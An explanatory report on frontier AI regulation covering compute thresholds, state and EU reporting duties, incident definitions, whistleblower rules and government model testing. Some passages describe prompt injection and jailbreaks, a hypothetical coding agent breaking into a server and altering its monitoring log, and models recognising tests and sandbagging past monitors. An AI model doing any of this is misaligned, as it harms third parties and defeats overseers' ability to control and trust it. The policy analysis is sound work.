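# Regulatory infrastructure for frontier AI, and why scientists who rely on peer review may call for it early

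## What is regulatory infrastructure for frontier AI?

Regulatory infrastructure for frontier AI is the set of institutions, duties and powers that let a government learn about the most capable AI models and respond to them. It includes registers of models, duties to report accidents, public bodies that test models, auditors, technical standards, and regulators who can fine a developer or halt a release. This infrastructure is roughly comparable to the vehicle register and number plates, without which police could hardly enforce an ordinary rule such as a speed limit.

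*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) defines legal infrastructure in general as the rules, institutions and processes that produce substantive rules and put them into effect. Hadfield notes that American authorities keep registers of cars, pesticides, medical devices and securities offerings, but had none specifically for AI when she wrote. She argues that the debate has mostly been about which limits to impose on AI, and has largely neglected how a government would learn enough to choose them.

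### Frontier AI, and how a law can identify it

"Frontier AI" refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that companies build on them. A single general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about chemistry, whereas older systems did one job, such as scoring credit applications.

The idea of special regulatory machinery for these models goes back to a white paper with 24 authors from universities, think tanks, a law firm and AI companies (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023). *Frontier AI Regulation* defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models (models that learn from broad data and that people can adapt to many tasks) that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Examples of such capabilities include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon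 and evading human control through deception. Because the definition covers models that only might be dangerous, developers would have duties before anyone knew whether their models were, and those duties are partly meant to find out. The definition excludes narrow tools, even dangerous ones. Researchers had already set a drug-discovery system to look for poisons, and it produced over 40,000 candidate molecules, but the purpose of such a tool is plain from the start, so more targeted law can deal with it.

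A statute needs a criterion that is easier to measure than "could be dangerous". The usual choice is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, defines FLOP as operations *per second*, but that is a measure of hardware speed. Anderljung and colleagues suggested 10^26 FLOP as a first threshold because estimates put it above any training run up to then.

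Compute is a poor measure of danger, as even those who defend its use acknowledge. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that thresholds of compute or cost may be the only workable proxy until governments have agencies that can evaluate models well. They add that if the threshold only triggers a duty to register, a mistake results in some unnecessary paperwork. That burden may grow. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that a threshold fixed today will cover more and more models, and eventually smaller firms that may be unable to comply.

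A compute threshold can also miss gains in capability, because a count of training operations leaves out whatever happens when a model is used. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis with guidance from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, recent gains have come increasingly from work after the initial training and from extra computing power at the time of use. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines frontier AI by capability instead, with no compute threshold. That is closer to what regulators care about, though it is hard to see how a company could be sure in advance whether such a law covered it.

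### Three problems for a regulator

Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons why rules for particular sectors, such as policing or power grids, would not cover some of the most severe risks.

They called one the unexpected capabilities problem. A model's average error tends to fall smoothly as developers add compute and data, but particular skills can appear abruptly. The paper's examples include modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Researchers dispute how sudden these jumps are, but the argument holds even if they are gradual, because people keep finding new abilities in models already on the market. Telling a model to think step by step improved its answers, as did giving it a calculator or a search engine, with the underlying model largely unchanged. Years after OpenAI released GPT-3, a user found a string of characters that made it malfunction.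 Testing seems to have become harder since the paper was published. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

The deployment safety problem concerns models already in use. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find wordings, known as jailbreaks, that get around the refusals. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email that make an AI assistant reading the mailbox send the owner's private data to a stranger. Better engineering helps, and Bengio and colleagues find that such attacks succeed less often than they used to, though still at a relatively high rate. But some of the difficulty lies outside the model. The same piece of persuasive writing may be office communication or propaganda depending on who sends it, and the developer usually cannot see who the sender is.

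The proliferation problem is that models spread. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, while running one cost far less, so many more people could misuse such a model than could build it. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model (the learned numbers that make up a model) to researchers who applied, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. Nobody can recall weights once they are public. Outside groups can also reproduce a model, though this takes longer. One group matched AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-structure model, and released its version in about two years.

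The problems compound because a developer that misses a dangerous capability will not build safeguards against it, and copies of the model may then reach criminals or hostile states, whom regulators cannot fine. This is why Anderljung and colleagues wanted oversight to begin during development and continue after release.

Hadfield adds a difficulty that is more commercial than technical. A government laboratory can test a car by buying one and crashing it, but the training methods and data behind a frontier model are trade secrets, and universities cannot afford to build their own copy. Governments therefore know largely what the companies have chosen to disclose.

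### The three building blocks of 2023

The white paper's answer had three parts, which its authors called building blocks.

- **Standard-setting.** Developers, academics, safety experts and consumer representatives work out what a careful developer does. Good practice becomes a written standard and may later become law.
- **Registration and reporting.** Developers disclose information about their models and how they make them, auditors check it, and the law protects employees who report dangers. The aim is to let regulators see what they are regulating.
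- **Compliance mechanisms.** These range from voluntary certification, through an authority that can fine and publicly name offenders, to licensing, under which a developer needs official permission before it trains or releases a model.

The authors thought governments could start on standards and visibility immediately. They considered licensing warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence suggested possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate, and they thought it could be excessive for the models of the time. They also warned that rules made too early might become hard to change, that a regulator without enough expertise might end up serving the industry, and that regulation can strengthen the leading companies. The last warning has some bearing on the paper itself, because several of its authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Microsoft. In a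 summary for general readers, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager called suspicion about this "healthy" and left open whether licensing was warranted or feasible at that point.

In the same month, Hadfield, also one of the 24 authors, proposed a more modest design with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly. They called for a national registry that would require disclosure to the government but no particular tests or standards.

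Later proposals mostly rearrange the same parts, each of which covers something the others don't. An incident report is a notice to an authority that a model has caused serious harm or come close to it. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. A third-party audit is an outside check of whether a developer complies with the law or with its own published commitments.

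| Part | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Who is building what? | Whether the model is dangerous |
| Incident reports | What went wrong? | Harm that nobody has noticed, or that has yet to happen |
| Evaluation | What can a model do? | How it will behave outside the test |
| Third-party audit | Does a developer keep its word? | Whether the promise was strict enough |
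| Enforcement | Who can intervene? | When intervention is justified |

*AI Model Registries* (2024) treats registration as the foundation of regulatory infrastructure because a government needs to know which models exist before it can enforce rules or write better ones. Incident reporting seems to be among the least developed parts. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries using public information through August 2026 and found reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses in fewer than 30% of them.

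### Process rules and substantive rules

Most of these parts are process regulation, meaning rules on how developers work, such as requirements to document, test and report. Substantive regulation restricts what they may build, release or do with a model. In an example from Casper and colleagues, a ban on a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is process regulation.

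The distinction is not always sharp. A duty to test a model before release is a process rule, but it becomes substantive if a model that fails the test must stay off the market. Licensing usually combines both kinds of rule.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) finds that, in practice, American nutrition labelling leaves much to private companies, with limited public resources for enforcement and no dependable remedy when a label is wrong. Requiring companies to disclose information may produce little knowledge if nobody checks what they disclose.

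That matters for AI because most of the new laws center on a document that the developer writes itself. This document, called a safety framework, is the developer's published account of how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. The core of a framework is usually an if-then commitment. For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon, then the company will tighten security, restrict access and monitor use. In the OpenAI framework that Bengio and colleagues describe, the company commits to halting further development at the top level, "Critical", until its safeguards meet a specified standard.

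These frameworks have weaknesses because they began as voluntary promises. Each company picks its own risks and thresholds. Few state a numerical limit on acceptable risk, as aviation and nuclear power do, and there were no standardised external audits when Bengio and colleagues surveyed them. Legislators have nonetheless built on them. CSIS compared nine texts, including six American state bills and the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, and found the same four duties in all of them: write a safety framework, publish it, assess a model's risks, and take measures to reduce those risks. Much of the emerging law therefore requires companies to make promises that were once voluntary, and its value depends heavily on whether outsiders can tell if companies keep them.

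### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to decide how much regulatory infrastructure to build while they know little about the risks, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Policymakers who act early on weak evidence may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, the damage may be done before it arrives.

If a government had written detailed rules around the size of training runs in 2023, it would now be partly regulating the wrong thing, because so much progress comes from other sources. But a government that waits for proof that a model is dangerous may get it only after the weights are public. The evidence is robust for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, while for risks that depend on future capabilities it consists of laboratory studies, modelling exercises and theory. Bengio and colleagues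 recommend no policy. Casper and colleagues argue that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but is a reason to adopt process rules now, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

### From 2023 to late 2026

Official action began within months of the white paper. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers to notify the government of training runs above a set size and share the results of safety tests. In November governments held the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England. In May 2024 leading developers promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and the EU's AI Act became law that year. Support then weakened in the United States. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a demanding state bill with a shutdown requirement, in September 2024, and President Trump revoked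 Biden's order in January 2025. Newsom signed a lighter law based on transparency in September 2025, New York's governor signed another that December, and Illinois followed in 2026. According to CSIS, federal interest revived after April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model with a reported ability to find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, but the June executive order only set up a voluntary scheme for giving the government access to models before release. In November the European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*), and the Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says the shape of any AI effort there was still unclear. Bills for mandatory audits, incident reports and pre-release evaluations were already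 before Congress, but none had become law when Tam surveyed the field in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* late that month.

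## What would developers have to report, and to whom?

As of late 2026, two legal regimes require frontier developers to report on themselves, and two more soon will. The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and California's since January 2026. New York's and Illinois's begin on January 1, 2027.

The American texts are the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common template, and long passages match word for word. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*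 (2026). Illinois followed on July 6, though Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* notes that many of its law's duties start only in 2028.

The EU's AI Act sets the legal duties in general terms, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes in detail how a company can meet them. Independent experts wrote the Code, and those who led work on its safety chapter included Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, whose reports on frontier AI appeared in the previous section. Signing is voluntary. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, explains that a company may show compliance by other means and that the Commission could not start enforcing the rules until August 2, 2026.

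Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* presents SB 53 as an attempt to start with structured transparency and build the evidence for later rules. Casper and colleagues made roughly the same case for process regulation. This approach works only if the information reaches somebody who can use it, so the recipient's powers matter as much as the report's contents.

### Which developers the laws cover

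The three states use the same two definitions. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which are further training that shapes the model's behaviour. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

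Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must publish a short report when they release a model, report serious incidents, and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. New York originally defined large developers by compute but switched to revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The state exempts academic research at its accredited universities.

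The EU threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than this has capabilities that create "systemic risk", and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold. The Act has no revenue test, although smaller companies that sign the Code may file less detailed reports.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball, a policy writer, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, propose that regulation start with the large companies at the frontier rather than with a threshold on the model. Whether the law applied would depend on a feature of the company, such as its annual spending on AI research and development.

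They argue partly that training compute has become a worse guide to what a model can do. They also argue that some risks depend on how a company runs itself, such as whether thieves can steal a model's weights or whether staff give an unreleased model too much freedom inside the company. A law that attaches its duties to one finished model can easily miss these risks. A spending test would also spare a start-up or a university that trains one large model, and it would not need revising each time researchers found a cheaper way to train.

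The obvious drawback is that a small firm with a very capable model escapes these requirements. This could happen if training became much cheaper, or if a firm built a strong model by training it on a stronger model's answers. The California Legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may then be necessary.

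Casper and colleagues defend compute only as a stopgap until governments can evaluate models themselves. SB 53 treats it in much the same way. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions. It must consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

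Compute does well on the first of these criteria because a company plans and pays for its hardware before a training run begins. But compute is hard to verify, since outsiders usually have to estimate it. Revenue is much easier to check but provides no information about the model.

The states apply the heavier duties only to companies that meet both the compute test and the revenue test, which achieves only part of what Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted. The revenue test therefore exempts small firms but can't extend the law to anyone else. A rich company whose best model took slightly less than 10^26 operations has no duties at all. A laboratory with billions from investors and nothing yet to sell counts as small, whatever it has trained. Research spending would probably have been a better measure than revenue for such a laboratory.

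### Registration

New York and Illinois forbid large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. Developers file the statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services in New York, and with the Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security in Illinois. It lists the company's names and addresses, its major owners (for a private company, anyone with a stake of 5% or more), and three contacts for officials. Developers must renew it every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, or sooner if the information changes materially.

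Both offices publish a list of the companies that have filed, and both charge those companies for the cost of administering the law. A company that doesn't file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company the duty covers.

This is registration rather than licensing, although nobody may operate without filing, because neither statute lets the office reject a complete statement on the grounds that a model seems dangerous. The register covers companies, and the statutory list of contents doesn't include models, training runs or capabilities. The proposals for model registries in the previous section went much further. New York's office has some room to go beyond the list, because it decides the form of the statement and may ask for more information.

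California doesn't require frontier developers to register. Officials can identify them from what the companies publish and submit, which works for well-known developers but may miss others.

Under Article 52 of the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will cross it. The duty can therefore arise during training, early enough for the Commission to ask questions before release. The Commission also keeps a public list of models with systemic risk.

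### Safety frameworks and release reports

A large frontier developer in the three states must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds the company uses to recognise dangerous capabilities, what it does when a model crosses one, its use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of using models internally. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. In Illinois this duty starts in 2028.

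None of the states sets the thresholds. A company can face a civil penalty for breaking its own framework, so a vaguer framework leaves it with fewer commitments it could be penalized for breaking. A company can also weaken its commitments, provided it publishes the new text and its reasons in time. New York requires slightly more than the others because the framework there must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject.

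The second document is a transparency report, which a developer must publish before or when it makes a new or substantially modified frontier model available. Every frontier developer must give basic facts, including the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their framework. The system cards that companies already publish with new models can serve as the report if they contain this information.

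Companies may black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must keep the full version for five years and, as far as they safely can, describe what kind of material they removed and why. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Illinois's law calls for the risk summaries to be machine-readable so others can check them more easily. It is also the only one of the three to require a yearly independent audit of compliance.

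Letting developers report "at the same time" as they release a model limits what the reports can prevent. An official in Sacramento may read about the model's risks on the day the public gets access to it, and on the same website as everyone else.

In the EU, developers report more to the government than to the public. Companies that sign the Code notify the Commission's AI Office of their framework. They also send it a Safety and Security Model Report before they put a model on the market, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) points out. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, the framework must include criteria for deciding which risks are acceptable, and the company commits to using them to decide whether to go ahead. The public gets summaries "as necessary". The company doesn't need the Office's approval to release the model, but the Office receives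 the company's reasoning beforehand.

### Models in use inside the company

A company may use a model internally for months before selling it, so a report due at release comes too late to cover the risks of that use. During those months the model may write much of the company's code and have access to its servers and perhaps its security systems. All three states therefore require large developers to send the government a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

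Companies submit a summary every three months by default, but they can propose another reasonable schedule. In California, the company specifies the schedule and informs the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. In New York and Illinois, the receiving office has to agree to it.

These summaries are exempt from public records laws, and only authorised staff may see them. New York's office can pass them to other government bodies. The California and Illinois provisions on sharing mention incident reports but not internal-use summaries, so it is unclear whether an emergency official could forward an alarming summary to, say, a federal laboratory with the expertise to judge it. SB 53 also gives the official no express power to ask for the full assessment.

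Another weakness in the wording is that a company sends a summary of "any" assessment it has made, so a company that makes none has nothing to send under this provision. Its framework is supposed to prevent that by describing how it assesses internal use, and it must comply with the framework. But the company writes the framework itself, so the duty is only as demanding as the company makes it.

### What counts as an incident

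The three states define a "critical safety incident" identically. It is one of the following:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

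"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

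Under these laws, a developer would not have to report the theft of the complete weights of the world's most capable model unless somebody got hurt. Deception of the developer is the only incident that counts before any harm occurs. Aviation regulators learn a great deal from near misses, but these definitions exclude most of them.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reviewed reporting in nine safety-critical industries to work out how an American system might be set up. It covers only harm that AI causes to safety and rights, not attacks by outsiders on AI systems. The state laws put both into one definition, but their requirement of injury makes more sense for harm caused by AI, such as a crash, than for attacks. If someone steals a model's weights, the theft is a warning even if no one has been injured yet.

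Deadlines vary more than definitions. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. SB 1047, the vetoed predecessor to California's law, set a limit of 72 hours, which Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* calls "aggressive". New York and Illinois have since adopted 72 hours. In both states the time starts when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the developer can't wait for its own investigation to finish. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

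The report gives the date, the reason the event qualifies and a short, plain description. The reporting forms must also cover whether the model was in internal use. No state requires an analysis of the cause. The offices that receive the reports must review them and may share them with other parts of government. They also publish anonymous, aggregated reports once a year, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

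New York's office has the most power, because it can write regulations and may consider additional reporting duties, including what a company must disclose after an incident. California's Office of Emergency Services has a much narrower power to make rules, but it can designate an equivalent federal reporting scheme and let companies use that instead. New York and Illinois have similar provisions, but New York still requires copies of incident reports sent to federal authorities. California doesn't, so it could stop receiving incident reports if Congress created such a scheme.

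European law defines a serious incident more broadly, with no minimum of 50 victims or a billion dollars in damage. According to Standard Intelligence's compliance guide *Incident reporting*, Article 3(49) of the AI Act covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. These count even if the AI system causes them only indirectly.

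The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report such incidents "without undue delay". The Code sets limits of two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* attributes the two-day and five-day limits to the Act. That seems to be a mistake, because the Act's own limits in days, in Article 73, apply to high-risk AI systems such as those used in hiring. A company that hasn't signed the Code therefore has only the Act's vaguer duty.

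A European report is also much more detailed. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), it includes a timeline, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's role, the corrective measures and a root cause analysis. The company sends updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report is due within 60 days after that.

Companies may hesitate to send a regulator evidence against themselves. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's position is that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the firm says it is not yet clear whether this will hold in practice. The state laws contain no such assurance, but they exempt incident reports from public records requests.

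### One incident under four regimes

Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $2 billion sells a frontier model in all four jurisdictions. Its own engineers also use the model as a coding agent. One weekend the agent needs data to finish a task, finds a password left in public code, and logs in without permission to the server of a delivery company in Belgium. It copies customer records, and the delivery company spends $200,000 on cleaning up. Nobody is hurt. The developer's security team discovers this at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027.

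This is probably not a critical safety incident under the California, New York and Illinois laws, so the developer wouldn't have to report it. The provision on unauthorised access covers only the developer's own weights, not somebody else's computer. The developer has arguably lost control of its model, but that counts only if it causes death or injury, which it didn't here. An unsupervised cyberattack is on the list of catastrophic behaviours, but the damage is one five-thousandth of the threshold.

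Now suppose the agent also altered the activity log its developer uses for monitoring, to hide what it had done. This looks like deception aimed at the developer's controls, and it happened outside any test. It becomes reportable if it also shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". The developer judges this first and has an interest in the answer. An optimistic safety team could call the episode a clumsy shortcut by a model that posed no larger danger, and the statutes give no examples that would show which reading is right.

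If the developer concludes on Monday morning that the event qualifies, it has until 9 a.m. on Thursday, March 4, to report to New York and Illinois. Its report to California is due by March 16.

The EU would probably hear about the incident even without the altered log. A break-in that exposes customer records could well be a serious cybersecurity breach, which the Code requires developers to report within five days. It might also breach data-protection law, which protects a fundamental right. Neither is certain, because Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves open.

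| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in alone | Probably not reportable | Probably not reportable | Probably not reportable | Probably reportable |
| Break-in and altered log | Reportable if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Same test | Same test | Probably reportable |
| Deadline | 15 days: March 16 | 72 hours: March 4 | 72 hours: March 4 | 5 days under the Code: March 6 |
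| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Maximum penalty for silence | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

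For this developer, the American maximum for a first violation is $1 million in each state, or 0.05% of a year's revenue, while 3% of turnover would be $60 million. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that New York's legislature first proposed penalties of $10 million, and $30 million for repeat offences, ten times the final figures. A $1 million fine is unlikely to deter a company of this size, but a public lawsuit by an attorney general might.

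If the same developer had revenue of $400 million, it would still have to report the altered log in all three states. But the statutes penalize only large frontier developers, so it would face no penalty under them for failing to report. The drafters appear to have done this to protect small firms.

In a more troubling variation, the agent breaks into a hospital's network and interferes with the machines that deliver drugs, but nobody has been injured yet. Even though patients are in danger, the 24-hour rule, read literally, doesn't apply unless the agent also deceived its developer. The rule covers only a *critical safety incident* that poses an imminent risk, and loss of control counts as such an incident only once it has caused death or injury. Any sensible company would call the hospital at once, and other laws might require it to. A small amendment to the statutes would close the gap.

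### Employees who know more than the report

The developer decides whether an event meets the definition, so its own staff are most likely to notice a wrong decision. California and Illinois protect some of them.

In California, a frontier developer may not punish a "covered employee" for a disclosure to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate, or use a contract to prevent such a disclosure. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the law. A covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who sees the altered log can rely only on the state's general whistleblower law.

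Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports from covered employees. Whoever makes a report gets a monthly update on the investigation. Officers and directors see the reports and the company's responses every quarter, except those about their own alleged wrongdoing.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. She has to show that her disclosure was more likely than not a contributing factor. If she does, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons. The court can order temporary relief during the case and award her legal fees if she wins.

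Illinois copied California's whistleblower protections and internal reporting channel, and added its own emergency agency to the list of bodies that can receive protected reports. California's list omits its Office of Emergency Services, although that office receives the incident reports. Illinois left out California's rules on proof and legal fees, and relies on its existing whistleblower law for remedies.

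MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that earlier drafts of New York's act had whistleblower protections, and that the final version dropped them along with third-party audits. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the Union's general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act.

If the company wrongly decides that the altered log isn't reportable, the engineer who finds the break-in can take evidence of a violation to California's attorney general. If nobody altered the log, the company has probably broken no reporting rule, and she would be risking her job on a prediction, though she may well be right. She would have to show reasonable cause to believe that a $200,000 break-in by software points to a danger on the scale of 50 deaths or a billion dollars.

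## Who would test frontier models and check developers' claims?

The state laws mostly rely on developers to report on themselves. To check those reports, outsiders need access to the model, the company's records or its staff. Governments have set up laboratories to test models, and Illinois has become the first state to require private audits. Since March 2026, a few researchers have also worked inside the companies.

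### Government laboratories

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both began as "AI Safety Institutes" after the Bletchley summit, and both governments dropped "safety" from the names in 2025. AISI is part of Britain's technology ministry, and CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement standards agency. The British government put £100 million into AISI's predecessor in 2023, while Congress allowed the American institute up to $10 million in its first budget.

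Neither can order a company to hand over a model, so each tests what developers agree to provide. CAISI has announced agreements with five companies. Those with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, and MeriTalk reports that CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. Neither announcement included Meta.

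NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes how companies give CAISI models before release, often with the safeguards reduced or removed. If a model refuses to help with an attack, testers learn little about whether it could. Officials from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models the public had not seen.

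The announcement gives that count but doesn't show what the tests found or whether any company changed a release because of them. CAISI is also the industry's main point of contact in the government, and it tracks how American models compare with foreign ones. It needs the companies' cooperation to do its work, so it has some reason not to embarrass them.

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 keeps this voluntary approach. It asks developers for about a month of access before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. A month is probably enough to run existing tests, but it leaves little time to build a new one if a model does something unexpected.

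### What a test can show

AISI has published detailed results on Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model whose restricted release revived interest in Washington in April 2026. The most informative come from AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones", a simulated company network for practising attacks. It divides a complete attack into 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Evaluators give the model access to the network, tell it to attack, and count the steps it completes within a limit of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes).

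AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete every step of the test, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

AISI concluded from this only that the model can attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself once somebody has given it access. The range has no defenders and few of the defensive tools that real companies often use, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't say how it would do against a well-defended target. Mythos Preview didn't finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which imitates industrial control systems. But it got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so AISI learned almost nothing about its skill with industrial machinery.

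In May, Anthropic gave AISI a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of the same model. It finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Ten attempts is a small sample. The two versions together had nine successes in twenty attempts on "The Last Ones", and if they were equally good, the newer one would get six or more of those nine about 18% of the time. But no model had finished "Cooling Tower" before, so the improvement is probably real.

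A test result therefore applies only to one version of a model, tested on one day with one budget. A developer could give a government laboratory a checkpoint a month before release, keep training, and sell a noticeably stronger model. Illinois's law would require a new transparency report only if the further training counted as a "substantial" modification, and Mondaq points out that the law doesn't define that term.

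Tests also become too easy as models improve. AISI keeps a separate set of shorter hacking tasks to estimate how fast models are improving. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of task a model could complete reliably was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview then completed the six longest tasks on every attempt. AISI limits these tests to 2.5 million tokens, one-fortieth of what it allows on the range, partly because models would otherwise succeed too often for it to calculate a trend. The limit lets AISI compare models over time, but it understates what the newest ones can do. AISI is now building harder ranges with active defenders.

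### Models that recognise a test

All of this depends on a model doing its best when tested, or at least behaving as it would elsewhere. "Evaluation awareness" is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model with this ability could hide a skill ("sandbagging") or behave well only while it believes somebody is watching.

There is fairly good evidence that models can recognize tests and deliberately underperform on them, but less evidence that they do so to mislead evaluators in practice. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) collects several findings. While OpenAI was training its o3 model to be more capable, the rate at which the model's written reasoning mentioned being in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. That measure misses any awareness the model doesn't write down. OpenAI also found that Astra, its newest flagship model, can deliberately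 underperform in ways that escape monitors built to catch sandbagging. The testers had prompted Astra to underperform, so the finding doesn't show whether it would ever do so unasked.

Tests of skill are more reliable than tests of conduct. A model can't fake the takeover of a network unless the test has a loophole, so success on AISI's range is solid evidence of skill, though failure is ambiguous. In tests of conduct, good behavior is ambiguous, because a trustworthy model and a model that picks up signs of a test would both behave well. Anthropic's automated tests found no severe problem in an experimental model that turned out to be very willing to join a simulated cyberattack.

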